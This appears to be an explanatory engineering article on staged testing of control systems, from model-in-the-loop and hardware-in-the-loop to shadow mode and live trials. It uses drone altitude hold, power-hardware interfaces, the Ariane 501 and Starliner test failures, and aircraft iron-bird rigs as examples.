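# Testing in Stages Between Simulation and Live Operation: Hardware-in-the-Loop, Shadow Mode and Limited Live Trials

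## What changes at each stage between simulation and live operation

Staged testing brings a new control system into use through a series of tests, each of which replaces something simulated with something real. Engineers who build flight controls, car electronics or power converters usually begin with a computer model of the whole system, then bring in the real code, the real computer, the real machinery and finally the outside world. They do this mostly to reduce risk. In *Hardware In The Loop Simulator in UAV Rapid Development Life Cycle*, Adiprawita, Ahmad and Semibiring (2007) argued that field trials are the dangerous part of developing a drone's autopilot, and that rigorous simulation on the ground beforehand reduces the danger.

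Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025) set out a four-stage testing process for drones in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline*, but they say many commercial firms skip the early stages and go straight to flying because they lack time, money or equipment.

### A drone that holds its height

A drone holding its altitude illustrates the basic terms. The *controller* is whatever decides the actions, here a short program on the drone's flight computer. The *plant* is whatever the controller acts on, here the motors, propellers, frame and surrounding air. A barometer measures air pressure, which falls with height, so the program can use it to estimate the drone's altitude.

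ArduPilot's *Altitude Hold Mode*, a manual page for an open-source autopilot, describes the next steps. The program multiplies the difference between the target and measured heights by a fixed number, the *gain*, to get a desired climb rate. It converts that rate into a desired acceleration, then converts the difference between desired and actual acceleration into motor power. The drone moves, the pressure changes, and the program starts again from the new reading. This path from action to next observation is called *feedback*.

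A test is *closed loop* if the controller's actions change what it observes next. It is *open loop* if someone records the controller's outputs but those outputs have no effect on what it observes next. A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Suppose the program updates ten times a second and, to keep things simple, the drone reaches any commanded climb rate at once. With a gain of *K*, each update multiplies the height error by 1 − 0.1*K*. A gain of 2.5 leaves 75% of the error after each update, so the drone settles at its target. Now let a programmer misplace the decimal point and type 25. The multiplier becomes −1.5. A drone that starts one metre too low is 1.5 metres too high a tenth of a second later, then 2.25 metres too low, and so on until it hits something. (A real drone lacks the power to swing that wildly, but it would swing.)

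When the same faulty program is fed a recording of the previous day's flight, in which the drone stayed within 4 centimetres of its target, it orders climbs of up to a metre per second where the correct program ordered 10 centimetres per second. An attentive engineer might well notice. But the runaway never happens, because the program's orders have no effect on the recorded flight.

*Fidelity* is how closely a test reproduces the real system in the respects that matter to the question asked. A simulated barometer that gives the true height plus a little random noise can catch the misplaced decimal point. It cannot show the effect of bright sunshine, although ArduPilot lists light striking the barometer as a cause of sudden altitude changes. Regulators ask about fidelity too. New international rules on automated driving require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including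 virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

### The stages, one by one

Work normally starts with *model-in-the-loop* testing (MIL), a desktop simulation in which the controller and plant both exist only as models. *How Do We Know Our System Will Actually Work?*, from MathWorks, which makes the modelling software Simulink, lists faults that engineers can catch cheaply at this stage: an unstable loop, a controller that chatters around its target, and fallback logic that fails to start when a sensor drops out. ArduPilot's altitude hold has another problem that could be caught here. It fixes the target height at the moment the pilot switches the mode on. If the drone is climbing fast at that moment, it shoots past the target, and the program cuts the motors almost to minimum until the drone falls back. Desktop simulation will reveal this if the modeller thinks to try that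 case; otherwise, a pilot will discover it in flight.

In *software-in-the-loop* testing (SIL), the real control code, compiled for an ordinary computer, replaces the controller model, while the plant stays simulated. This stage exposes errors introduced in translating the model into code, such as rounding errors and unsuitable data types. For example, a program that stores height in centimetres as a signed 16-bit integer overflows just above 327 metres, a fault that would not appear in a model using ordinary decimal numbers. The open-source flight software PX4 runs this stage in lockstep, according to its *Simulation*. The flight code and simulated drone advance together, so an engineer can run the test faster than real time or pause it to step through the code.

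Jiang and colleagues used this stage to compare three generations of a drone that lands on a printed marker, all in the same simulated scenes. The first generation kept losing the marker during descent, for instance in glare or when a branch covered part of it. The third, with new mapping and route planning, crashed less often and missed fewer landings. Because the simulator handled pedestrians and vehicles poorly, the improvement is better evidence of how the drone would perform over farmland and rooftops than over a busy street.

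*Processor-in-the-loop* testing (PIL) runs the code on the type of chip that will run it in the air. The simulated plant still runs on the desktop and, as MathWorks explains, waits for the chip between steps. PIL therefore shows whether the chip computes the same answers as the desktop. It can also reveal that the chip can't run as many updates per second as planned.

In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing (HIL), a separate machine simulates the drone in real time, and the actual flight computer has to respond to signals as they arrive, without the simulation waiting for it. Delays and timing faults therefore tend to show up at this stage. Setups vary widely in how much real hardware they use. In *Lifting-wing Quadcopter Modeling and Unified Control* (2023), a simulator sends simulated accelerometer, barometer and magnetometer readings to the flight computer over a USB cable and receives motor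 commands back. PX4 likewise blocks the real motors and leaves the rest of the software running. PX4's *Hardware Simulation* also describes a version in which the physics model runs on the flight computer itself, with no second machine.

Such set-ups bypass the wiring that carries a real barometer's readings, but MathWorks' *What Is Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL)?* counts real wiring and real signal timing as a key component of the method. Two engineers may therefore use "HIL" for rather different tests. Even a partial version can reveal physical problems. When Jiang and colleagues ran their landing software on its real onboard computers and fed it camera images, the small vision computer produced enough heat at full power to need careful management.

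An *integrated rig* adds the vehicle's real machinery. Aircraft makers build an *iron bird*, a ground rig that joins an aircraft's actuators, hydraulics, electrics and flight computers. Drone rigs are simpler. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) gives a procedure for first tests. The tester takes the propellers off and checks that the right motors respond, then refits them, starts at about half of take-off thrust and holds the vehicle down with gloved hands while sending small commands, stopping at the slightest sign of instability. *Unified Simulation and Test Platform for Control Systems of Unmanned Vehicles* (2019) describes a quadcopter on a mount that let it turn freely about one axis, which was enough to measure how strongly its rolling motion is damped.

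A drone on a mount cannot climb, so to test altitude hold, engineers would have to calculate from the measured thrust how high it would have gone and feed that simulated height back to the controller. Testing on a rig like this is the first stage at which vibration from the real motors reaches the real sensors, and ArduPilot names high vibration as a cause of sudden rapid climbs when a pilot engages altitude hold.

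In *shadow mode* the new controller receives live inputs and computes actions, which are only logged. The proven altitude-hold program flies the drone on its ordinary work while the new one reads the same barometer. Testers no longer have to anticipate sunlight, weather and other conditions, because the new program encounters them during real flights. The new program can do harm only if the separation between the two fails, for instance if it takes processor time that the live program needs.

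A *limited live trial* lets the new controller operate the real system, within set limits on scope, time or possible damage. Jiang and colleagues flew their landing drone in a warehouse, attached to a safety line, and it landed within 5 centimetres of the marker's centre in repeated trials. The flights also exposed a weakness that earlier stages had only partly revealed: the drone recovered badly when part of the marker vanished and abruptly reappeared. The team added a routine that makes the drone hover and search, then moved to a university test field with wind and changing light.

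Prop wash, the air that the propellers push downwards, is the fault to watch for in altitude hold at this stage. Near the ground it disturbs the pressure at the barometer, and ArduPilot warns that this can make altitude hold erratic. The result is a feedback loop, because motor power affects the reading that the controller uses to set motor power. HIL doesn't reveal this unless the model includes prop wash. Shadow mode doesn't reveal it either, because the new controller's commands never reach the propellers.

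*Full operation* removes the limits. The problems still undiscovered are mostly rare or slow to develop. For example, a drone can drift up or down by a couple of metres as air pressure changes over a longer period.

| Stage | What is real | What is simulated | Loop | What a failure can damage | Fault that first becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing | Controller and plant | Closed | Nothing | Bad control design: overshoot, instability, missing fallback |
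| Software-in-the-loop | Control code | Flight computer, drone, air | Closed | Nothing | Coding errors: rounding, overflow, wrong data types |
| Processor-in-the-loop | Code on its target chip | Connections, drone, air | Closed, but the plant waits for the chip | At most a development board | Code too slow for the chip, or different answers on it |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Flight computer and, in fuller versions, its wiring | Drone and air, in real time | Closed | The flight computer | Delays, timing and interface faults |
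| Integrated rig | Flight computer, motors, propellers, power supply | Free flight | Closed, partly through a simulator | The drone, the rig, people standing near | Wrong motor responding, vibration |
| Shadow mode | Live inputs and the whole live system | Nothing, but the new controller's actions go unused | Open | The live system, if isolation fails | Inputs that nobody thought to simulate |
| Limited live trial | Everything, within limits | Nothing | Closed | Whatever lies inside the limits | Faults that arise when the controller's own actions disturb real inputs, such as prop wash |
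| Full operation | Everything | Nothing | Closed | Anything the drone can reach | Rare conditions, slow drift, wear |

### Why the stages do not form one scale

Moving from HIL to shadow mode replaces simulated inputs with real ones but opens the control loop, so the stages in the table don't become steadily more realistic from top to bottom. The misplaced decimal point would send the simulated drone out of control in HIL but would only look odd in a shadow log. The sunlight fault would appear in the shadow log, but would appear in HIL only if somebody had modelled it. A pass in one is weak evidence about the other, so neither can replace the other.

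Some experimental support comes from *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a paper on upgrading the AI components of machines such as robots. Tests in an isolated sandbox caught timeouts, policy breaches and all the faults in recovering from errors, but missed every case of unstable retrying. Those cases appeared when the same upgrades ran in shadow mode under live timing. The paper counts faults per random seed, which suggests a controlled experiment rather than robots at work, so the exact split between the two methods probably matters less than the fact that both were useful.

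The loop can also be partly closed, so that some parts of the simulation respond to the car and others do not. Researchers who test driving software often replay recorded traffic, in which the other road users follow their old paths whatever the test car does. *SinD 2.0* (2026) let nearby road users react instead, which made the test much harder for all the driving programs. Even the steadiest program's collision rate rose to 29.6%. Part of that rise may come from the simulated road users rather than from any weakness in the driving, since reactive traffic models can be unstable or unrealistic, as *DriveE2E* (2025) notes. In the DriveE2E benchmark, the car's actions change what the car itself sees, but the recorded traffic never responds.

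The list of stages is not fixed either. Herzner and Gonzalez-Arjona (2019), in *Closed-Loop Testing*, call the usual division into model, software and hardware a simplification and expect many intermediate forms in practice. The number of stages a project needs depends partly on how fast the plant changes. MathWorks suggests that a research prototype of a slow system, such as battery cooling, may not need to go beyond PIL. A motor drive changes too quickly for a desktop simulation to keep up, so it needs HIL much sooner.

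### A controller and a plan

The systems discussed so far act repeatedly. The altitude-hold program, for example, is a rule that sets the power according to the drone's current height and its target height. The small drone in Bitcraze's *altitude hold* measures pressure 50 to 100 times a second, so a rule that acts on every reading makes at least 30,000 decisions in a ten-minute flight. Because later flights will use the same rule, a test flight is a sample of them.

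A *plan* is a sequence of actions to be carried out once, such as climbing to 40 metres, crossing the river, lowering a parcel onto a particular balcony and returning. It may rely on controllers, for example to hold the altitude at 40 metres, but the sequence itself does not repeat. Confusingly, engineers also use "open-loop" to describe plans. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) applies the term to a vehicle whose actions come from pre-set inputs, whatever its current state. An open-loop test is almost the opposite, because in shadow mode the controller receives observations but its actions are not carried out, whereas a plan of this rigid kind is carried out without any observation changing it.

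A plan can include checks and branches, which restore some feedback, but it still happens only once. Flying the first half of a drone delivery as a trial completes half the delivery, and after the parcel lands there is no second delivery in which to apply the lesson. It is harder to say how far staged testing can help with such a plan than with controlling the drone's altitude.

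## Testing control code and its computer against a simulated plant

A controller that acts thousands of times during a flight can do the same on a desk, as long as a simulated plant gives it realistic sensor readings and calculates the effects of its commands.

### Comparing the code with the model

Once the altitude-hold design has passed its desktop simulation and a programmer or code generator has turned it into a program, SIL testing usually begins with a *back-to-back comparison*. An engineer feeds the same sequence of barometer readings to the model and the compiled code, then subtracts one set of outputs from the other. This first pass runs open loop because in a closed loop a tiny difference in one output changes the next reading, and the two flights may soon drift too far apart to compare line by line.

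The engineer has to decide how much the code's output may differ from the model's. The model might calculate to about 16 significant digits while the code stores height in whole centimetres, which shifts each reading by up to half a centimetre. With a gain of 2.5, this changes the ordered climb rate by up to 1.25 centimetres per second. A tolerance of 1 centimetre per second could fail correct code, while a tolerance of 2 would pass it. A tolerance of 50 would also pass a program that ignored every height error under 20 centimetres.

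Storing those centimetres in a signed 16-bit number, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767, also causes the overflow above 327 metres. A height of 340 metres is 34,000 centimetres, which doesn't fit, and on most processors the stored number wraps round to −31,536.

| True height (m) | Steps of 0.01 m | Number stored | Height the program reads (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 327.67 | 32,767 | 32,767 | 327.67 |
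| 328.00 | 32,800 | −32,736 | −327.36 |
| 340.00 | 34,000 | −31,536 | −315.36 |
| 975.36 | 97,536 | 32,000 | 320.00 |

If a drone is holding a height of 320 metres and a gust lifts it to 328, the program calculates that the drone is 647 metres too low and orders the fastest climb the motors can produce. The false reading rises with the drone and matches the 320-metre target only at a true height of 975 metres, where the drone would settle if its battery lasted that long.

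Clamping the stored number at 327.67 would fix the problem for this drone, but a drone with a target of 340 metres would never stop climbing, because its reading could never reach the target. A 32-bit number is a better fix because it can store heights of more than 21,000 kilometres.

The back-to-back comparison catches the overflow immediately if the tests include a height above 327.67 metres. *Code coverage*, the share of the program that ran during the tests, doesn't help here, because the line that stores the height runs on every update, even at ten metres. A test set could therefore reach 100% coverage without triggering the fault. Coverage does reveal code that no test has run, such as the branch that handles a failed barometer.

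Stricter kinds of coverage deal with decisions that depend on several conditions at once. Suppose a rule cuts the motors if the drone is low, slow and has its throttle closed. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, would execute all of the rule's code but would not reveal that the programmer had left out the throttle condition. To show that each condition matters, the tester needs four cases, one with all three true and three that each make a different condition false.

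Engineers search for problem values separately, by *sweeping* parameters such as the drone's weight, the battery voltage, the wind, the target height and the age of each reading. Six parameters with ten values each make a million combinations. If a 30-second flight takes 0.3 seconds to simulate, one computer can run them all in about three and a half days. In real time the same flights would take nearly a year, so engineers have to run large sweeps in SIL. Even there, they often sample combinations at random, since a seventh parameter would multiply the work by ten.

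Bhadani, Bunting and colleagues (2023), in *Approaches for Synthesis and Deployment of Controller Models on Automated Vehicles*, describe taking car-following controllers, which set a car's speed according to the vehicle ahead, from equations to an interstate highway near Nashville. In their SIL tests, the leading car replayed a recorded real drive, and a simulated car followed it under the new controller. They added delays and slightly irregular timing to the simulation because real signals have both.

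### The same code on its own chip

Code that passes on a desktop can still give different answers on the flight computer. In the C programming language, a plain integer has 32 bits on a desktop but only 16 on some small chips. If the altitude program stores height in centimetres as a plain integer, a height of 340 metres fits during SIL but overflows on a flight computer with a 16-bit integer.

Processor-in-the-loop testing repeats the back-to-back comparison with the code compiled for the target chip and running on it. The engineer sends the chip the same inputs and compares its outputs with the desktop's outputs. The test also measures how long each update takes and how much memory it uses. The longest update matters more than the average, since a flight computer that usually finishes in one millisecond but occasionally needs six will occasionally be late.

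The simulated plant pauses until the chip responds, so a late response has no effect at this stage. An engineer can add the measured computing time to the desktop model as a delay. This takes little effort and is well worth doing, but it leaves out the time that readings spend in filters, queues and cables.

### Running against the clock

In HIL the simulated plant runs in real time, without pausing for the controller. The simulator works in fixed time steps of, say, one millisecond. Within each step it has to read the motor commands, calculate how the drone has moved and put out new sensor signals. Unlike an ordinary simulation, it can't take smaller steps when the motion gets complicated, so engineers often simplify the plant model until the calculations reliably finish in time.

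The flight computer and the simulator can both miss deadlines, and the test has to log their misses separately. If the flight computer is late, the test has found a fault, but a late simulator in effect freezes the simulated air for a moment, so the engineer should discard the run. The log matters even more when the operating system doesn't guarantee timing. Bhadani and colleagues, for example, ran their car controllers under Linux without a real-time operating system and relied on software that starts tasks on a timer.

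The simulator also has to produce signals that the computer's inputs can accept. It converts a calculated height of 40 metres into a message in the format that the real barometer would send, a battery voltage into a small voltage on a pin, and a wheel's speed into a train of pulses. Engineers call this *signal conditioning*. The conditioning circuits can also be faulty, so it is sensible to check each wire separately before closing the loop.

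Engineers then cause failures deliberately, using switches in the rig to cut a sensor's wire, short it to the power supply, freeze its last value or drop every tenth message. They can do much of this in SIL by editing numbers, but a test on real wiring also shows whether the flight computer's electronics can distinguish a broken wire from a genuine reading of zero.

A simulator's fixed time step can create faults that the real plant doesn't have. A power converter switches a supply on and off, perhaps 10,000 times a second, and its output voltage depends on how much of each 100-microsecond cycle the switch is on. A simulator that samples the switch once per microsecond measures the "on" time to the nearest 1% of the cycle, which on a 400-volt supply is an error of up to 4 volts. If the switching period isn't quite a whole multiple of the time step, the error drifts slowly up and down, and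 an engineer may wrongly blame the controller for the oscillation.

HIL can also include far more of the real machine than its computer. Bhadani and colleagues had a real car follow a "ghost car". The controller received the distance and relative speed of an imaginary leader, generated from recorded driving, so a collision with it would have done no damage. The car followed a real vehicle only after this test worked. Unlike in their SIL tests, commands had to reach the car's own low-level controller as messages on its internal network.

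### What 30 milliseconds can do

Timing faults deserve a worked example, because the code can be correct in every line and the drone can still go out of control.

When a drone wobbles, its controller sends back a correction. At one frequency of wobble, called the *crossover frequency*, the correction is exactly as large as the wobble that caused it. Suppose this frequency is 10 radians per second, or one complete wobble every 0.63 seconds. The correction helps as long as it pushes against the motion. If it arrives half a cycle too late, it pushes the same way as the motion, and because it is as large as the wobble, the wobble sustains itself.

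The *phase margin* is the amount of extra delay that the loop can tolerate at the crossover frequency before this happens, measured in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. A margin of 45 degrees is an eighth of a cycle, which is 79 milliseconds when the cycle lasts 0.63 seconds. An extra 30 milliseconds of delay reduces the margin by 360 × 0.03 ÷ 0.63, or about 17 degrees. With 28 degrees left, the drone still flies but bounces more. By the usual rule of thumb, its overshoot after a sudden change of target grows from roughly a quarter of the change to nearly a half. With 79 milliseconds of added delay, the margin is gone and the wobble no longer dies away.

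A program that updates ten times a second holds each command for 100 milliseconds, so its commands are on average 50 milliseconds old. This delay reduces the loop's phase margin by about 29 degrees. Filters and cables add another 30 milliseconds, and the total of 80 is just past the limit, although the loop would have remained stable with either delay alone. Bhadani and colleagues similarly warn that moving a controller to a digital computer without retuning it can make the plant unstable.

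PX4's lockstep simulation pauses the simulated drone whenever the code needs time, so it would not show these effects unless somebody had added the delays by hand. HIL includes the delays that arise in the computer and its connections. The same calculation applies at much higher frequencies. OPAL-RT, a maker of real-time simulators, points out that a delay of 100 microseconds adds 36 degrees of phase lag at 1,000 cycles per second.

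### When the connection carries power

In the tests described so far, the simulator and controller exchange only signals. *Power HIL* connects the simulator to hardware that draws or delivers real electrical power, such as the inverter that turns a solar panel's direct current into alternating current for the grid. A laboratory can then test how the inverter behaves on a weak rural line without having such a line. But *Using Power-Hardware-in-the-Loop Experiments together with Co-simulation for the Holistic Validation* (2017) notes that the connection between the hardware and the simulator forms an additional closed loop. That loop can become unstable even when the inverter and the simulated grid both work correctly.

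The *ideal transformer method* is one of the most common ways to connect a real device to a simulated grid. The simulator calculates the voltage at the point where the device joins the grid, and a power amplifier applies that voltage to the device. A sensor measures the current the device draws, and the simulated grid then supplies the same current. The drawback is that this exchange takes time.

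The effect of an error in the amplifier's voltage depends on impedance, the opposition a circuit offers to current. If the simulated grid has an impedance of 1 ohm, the device has 2 ohms, and the amplifier's voltage is 10 volts too high, the device draws 5 amperes too much. One delay later, the simulator applies those extra 5 amperes to its 1-ohm grid, which makes the voltage 5 volts too low. After the next delay it is 2.5 volts too high, and the error keeps halving until it dies out.

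If the two impedances are swapped, the same 10-volt error draws 10 amperes too much, which makes the voltage 20 volts too low, then 40 too high. Each trip multiplies the error by −*Zs*/*Zh*, where *Zs* is the simulated impedance and *Zh* the hardware's. Here the error grows, as it did for the drone with the misplaced decimal point. In a real circuit the two impedances would share the voltage with no delay and no growing error.

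*Operational Range of Several Interface Algorithms for Different Power Hardware-In-The-Loop Setups* (2017), a review from a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, gives the general form of the loop gain as *e*^(−*sT*) × *A* × *M* × *Zs*/*Zh*. The first term represents a delay of *T*, while *A* and *M* describe how the amplifier and the measuring probe respond at each frequency. If the amplifier and probe are perfect and *Zs* and *Zh* are plain resistances, the test is stable only while *Zs*/*Zh* stays below 1. Shortening the delay does not change that limit, and it makes errors grow faster once the ratio exceeds it.

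Real equipment changes the stability limit, usually with a loss of accuracy. The Fraunhofer review calculated that filtering out everything above 1,000 cycles per second from the measured current would raise the permitted ratio to 3.13, but would distort the signals the test is meant to measure. In the laboratory, with a 53-ohm resistor as the device and a gentler filter, the set-up was stable only up to a ratio of about 1.5, beyond which the protection switched it off. The slower of the two amplifiers, with a delay of 90 microseconds against 30, still tolerated a wider range of ratios because its internal filters damped the loop.

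In *Power Hardware-in-the-loop Interfacing via H∞ Model Matching*, Eid, Meagher and colleagues (2025) tested how this limit depends on the strength of the grid. They connected household heaters to a simulated grid and varied its *short-circuit ratio*, a measure of how strong the grid is compared with the device. For a device running at its rated power, this is roughly the inverse of the impedance ratio. The ideal transformer method worked at ratios of 5 and above, became very inaccurate at 2 and was unstable at 1. It therefore performed worst on weak grids, which are a likely reason for running such a test.

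Eid and colleagues also designed a different interface, meant to make both sides behave as if a plain wire joined them. It stayed stable at every strength they tried, down to a ratio of 0.1. They caution that their design method did not explicitly account for changing conditions, so they can't formally credit it with the wider range. Heaters are also about the easiest kind of load, with no control loops of their own.

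The ratio can also change during a test. A battery charger, for example, lowers its impedance as it draws more current, so a test that begins well inside the stable range may leave it as the charger ramps up. Guillo-Sansano, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment and Development of Stability Enhancing Methods*, worked on an interface that adapts to such changes.

Errors can appear without any lasting instability. Dadkhah, Qi and Zhang (2026), in *PHIL Interface Evaluation in Data Center Application*, studied power supplies for data centres, where demand swings as AI training alternates between computing and communicating. They simulated everything, including the interface and its delay, to have a correct answer for comparison. Under a constant load, the ideal transformer method was out by about 4% in active power, much the same as a more elaborate method. In a simulated short circuit,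 however, the ideal transformer method produced oscillations and a high voltage spike that were absent from the reference case. An engineer who saw that spike in a real test could easily blame the power supply. The three researchers work for a company that sells such simulators, but this finding counts against the simplest way of using them.

### Why a pass can mislead

Bench tests can also miss faults, and the hardest to notice arise when the plant model shares the designer's mistakes. One person often writes both the controller and the simulated drone, or two people work from the same document. If that document gives the wrong sign for one axis of an accelerometer, both programs contain the wrong sign and the errors cancel. The drone then flies well on the bench but flips over at a real take-off. More simulated flights won't reveal the error, but a plant model written by someone else might,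 as might replaying real flights through the model to see whether the simulated drone moves as the real one did.

Simplified models cause similar problems. Car-following designs often treat the car as a point mass, and Bhadani and colleagues warn that such controllers may become unstable on a real vehicle. The team had to redesign one early controller that looked good in theory because it assumed that accelerations took effect instantly and relied on a speed reading that the test car could not supply directly.

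Engineers often compile a special version of the control code for the bench, with extra logging, motor outputs switched off or the watchdog (a timer that restarts a computer when it hangs) disabled. Each change alters the timing or removes code that will run in flight. It is safest to load the exact file that will fly and confirm the match with checksums. Bhadani and colleagues generated their controller as one package that could run in simulation and in the car, and they tagged each version so that the vehicles fetched the approved one automatically. Some products also contain code that recognises the test bench, which is a separate problem and often deliberate.

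Simulated signals also tend to be too clean. Suppose the altitude program calculates climb rate from the difference between successive barometer readings, 50 times a second. This works in a simulator without noise. But when a real drone is hovering, noise alone can make two successive readings differ by 10 centimetres, which gives a climb rate of 0.1 ÷ 0.02, or 5 metres per second. Timing can also be too clean, if every simulated reading arrives on time and none goes missing.

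### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software in the rocket's two identical inertial units, which measure its attitude and motion. Each unit converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a signed 16-bit integer, and the value was too large to fit. The software came from Ariane 4, where the value had always fitted, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

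The conversion raised an error instead of wrapping the number as in the altitude example, and the unit's specification required its processor to shut down after any such error. The standby unit had stopped for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The calculation that failed was of no use after lift-off. It belonged to a routine for aligning the unit on the ground, which kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an old Ariane 4 requirement. The developers had checked for conversions that might overflow and found seven variables at risk, but they protected only four to keep the processor's workload within a limit of 80%. They left the variable that overflowed unprotected because they wrongly reasoned that it could not grow too large.

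The project ran many closed-loop simulations with real electrical equipment, but software models stood in for both inertial units. The project had originally planned to include the real units and feed simulated signals into a test connector. It dropped that plan in 1992, arguing that the units had already passed their own tests, that the injected signals would be too imprecise for the navigation software, and that only a model could simulate certain failures. The timing also differed, with the unit working in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6.

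The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still thought the decision was wrong. A system test has to check the whole system for its particular mission, so a less accurate test with the real unit would have been better, and precision could have been checked separately by calculation. The Board recommended closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as technically feasible.

The missing trajectory probably mattered even more than the missing hardware. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the flight's actual trajectory and reproduced the failure, so a SIL test with the right inputs would have been enough to reveal the fault. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the unit's own tests never used it. The closed-loop tests did use it, but they replaced the unit with a model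 that lacked the faulty conversion. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) accordingly treats the loss as a case study in system engineering.

Injected failures didn't help either. The closed-loop tests included equipment breakdowns and the switch to a backup, which is a good test for random faults, but a software fault that stops both units at nearly the same moment leaves no working backup.

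### Starliner's 2019 test flight

On 20 December 2019 Boeing launched Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts, on an uncrewed test flight to the International Space Station. SpaceNews reported that the capsule had taken the time from its Atlas 5 rocket too early in the countdown, which left its mission clock wrong by 11 hours. After separating from the rocket, it therefore skipped the engine firing that should have put it into a stable orbit. Controllers on the ground commanded the firing manually, but the capsule used too much fuel in the process to reach the station.

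Boeing and the rocket's operator ended their joint launch simulations at separation, before the skipped firing, which was due about half an hour after lift-off. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said that running the simulation some minutes longer would have exposed the error. The team had tested the mission in pieces because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours.

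Testing a mission in separate pieces misses any fault that arises in one piece and does its damage in another. A test that begins at separation, for example, needs a starting value for the clock. Whoever sets up the test will presumably enter the correct value, so the test won't show what happens if an earlier phase sets the clock wrongly. Short tests also miss faults that take a long time to appear. If a program counts milliseconds in a 32-bit floating-point number, the count sticks at 16,777,216 because the format cannot represent the next whole number. This happens after about 4 hours and 40 minutes, so a four-hour test would not reveal the fault, however many times it was repeated.

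A second fault emerged during the flight, when engineers reviewed the software again. The capsule's service module, which holds its main thrusters, separates before re-entry and then fires thrusters to move clear of the crew capsule. This manoeuvre needed its own map of thrusters and valves, which the interface documents had left out. Without it, the module could have struck the crew capsule. Boeing had tested this part of the software with an emulator, a software stand-in, because the real propulsion controller was away at an engine test in New Mexico, and the emulator also had the wrong map. By the time of the flight the controller was back in the laboratory, so engineers could re-run the sequence on it, find the fault and send up a correction about three hours before landing.

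Mulholland gave this account before the joint NASA and Boeing review published its findings, and he denied that his team had taken shortcuts. *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* relays a report that members of NASA's safety advisory panel were surprised to learn that Boeing had not run a full end-to-end test with the rocket. In its summary of the review, NASA confirms the clock error and calls for end-to-end tests using emulators close enough to the real flight system to expose problems.

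The review ended with 80 recommendations. ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020) reports that 21 of them concerned testing and simulation, including a complete run before each flight on as much flight hardware as possible. Another called for checking that tests covered every software requirement with several logical conditions, which is the difficulty with the motor cut-off rule above. ExterraJSC's *Software Milestone Achieved by Starliner Team* reports that Boeing's later mission rehearsals ran for over 100 hours.

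Those rehearsals used real avionics and simulated sensor data, so they tested the software but not the valves and thrusters. An independent investigation of Starliner's 2024 flight, its first with astronauts, found hardware failures and gaps in how Boeing had qualified the equipment, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026).

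## Iron birds: ground rigs that join an aircraft's real systems

An iron bird is a ground rig that combines an aircraft's real machinery, and usually a cockpit, with a simulation of flight. Boeing's Starliner rehearsals, by contrast, left out the valves and thrusters.

### Why the rig copies the aircraft's layout

NASA built an iron bird for its F-8, a naval fighter that in 1972 became the first aircraft to fly under digital *fly-by-wire* control with no mechanical backup. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to a computer, which commands the actuators that move the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail. Tomayko's *Computers Take Flight* (2000) describes the rig as a second F-8 with the same computers, backup system and actuators as the one that would fly. Ground supplies provided its electricity and hydraulic pressure. According to NASA's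 *F-8 Digital Fly-By-Wire (DFBW) Iron Bird Simulator Cockpit*, engineers connected the ground supplies at the same points as the engine-driven supplies in the aircraft.

Gulfstream's rig for its G650 business jet also copied the aircraft's dimensions, according to MTS, which supplied the rig's loading equipment. One reason to copy them is that pipe length affects how a hydraulic system behaves. If oil flows at 5 metres per second along a 20-metre pipe to an actuator in the tail, and a valve at the far end shuts in 10 milliseconds, a pressure wave travels back towards the pump at roughly 1,200 metres per second. The wave returns to the valve after 33 milliseconds, too late to relieve the pressure while the valve is closing, so the pressure there rises by about 50 bar. In a 2-metre hose on a laboratory bench, the wave returns in about 3 milliseconds and the pressure rises by only about 17 bar.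 A pipe joint that survives on the bench might therefore leak in the aircraft.

Cables cause a similar problem. If a 28-volt supply sends 50 amperes through 30 metres of cable with a resistance of 1 milliohm per metre, the voltage drops by 1.5 volts. A unit that works at 28 volts on a bench may reset itself at 26.5 volts.

A rig can be useful without reproducing the layout of the aircraft being studied. Dell'Amico's *Designing a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation Test Bed for Aircraft Energy Management Applications* describes a rig that Saab donated to Linköping University in Sweden, where researchers use it to study many possible aircraft. They scale the simulated air loads so that each actuator works at the same fraction of its maximum force as its counterpart in the modelled aircraft. This works for studying energy use, but it wouldn't show whether a particular pipe will leak.

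### How to load a control surface without any wind

In flight, the air pushes back on a control surface. On the ground nothing does, so rig builders attach a second actuator that pushes against the first. At Linköping the two work on opposite arms of the same hinge, and the loop runs as follows:

1. The flight computer orders a deflection, and the real actuator moves the surface.
2. A sensor measures the actual deflection and sends it to the simulation.
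3. The simulation calculates how the aircraft responds, and how hard the air would twist the surface about its hinge at that speed and height.
4. The load actuator applies the corresponding force, while the simulation returns the aircraft's new motion to the flight computer.

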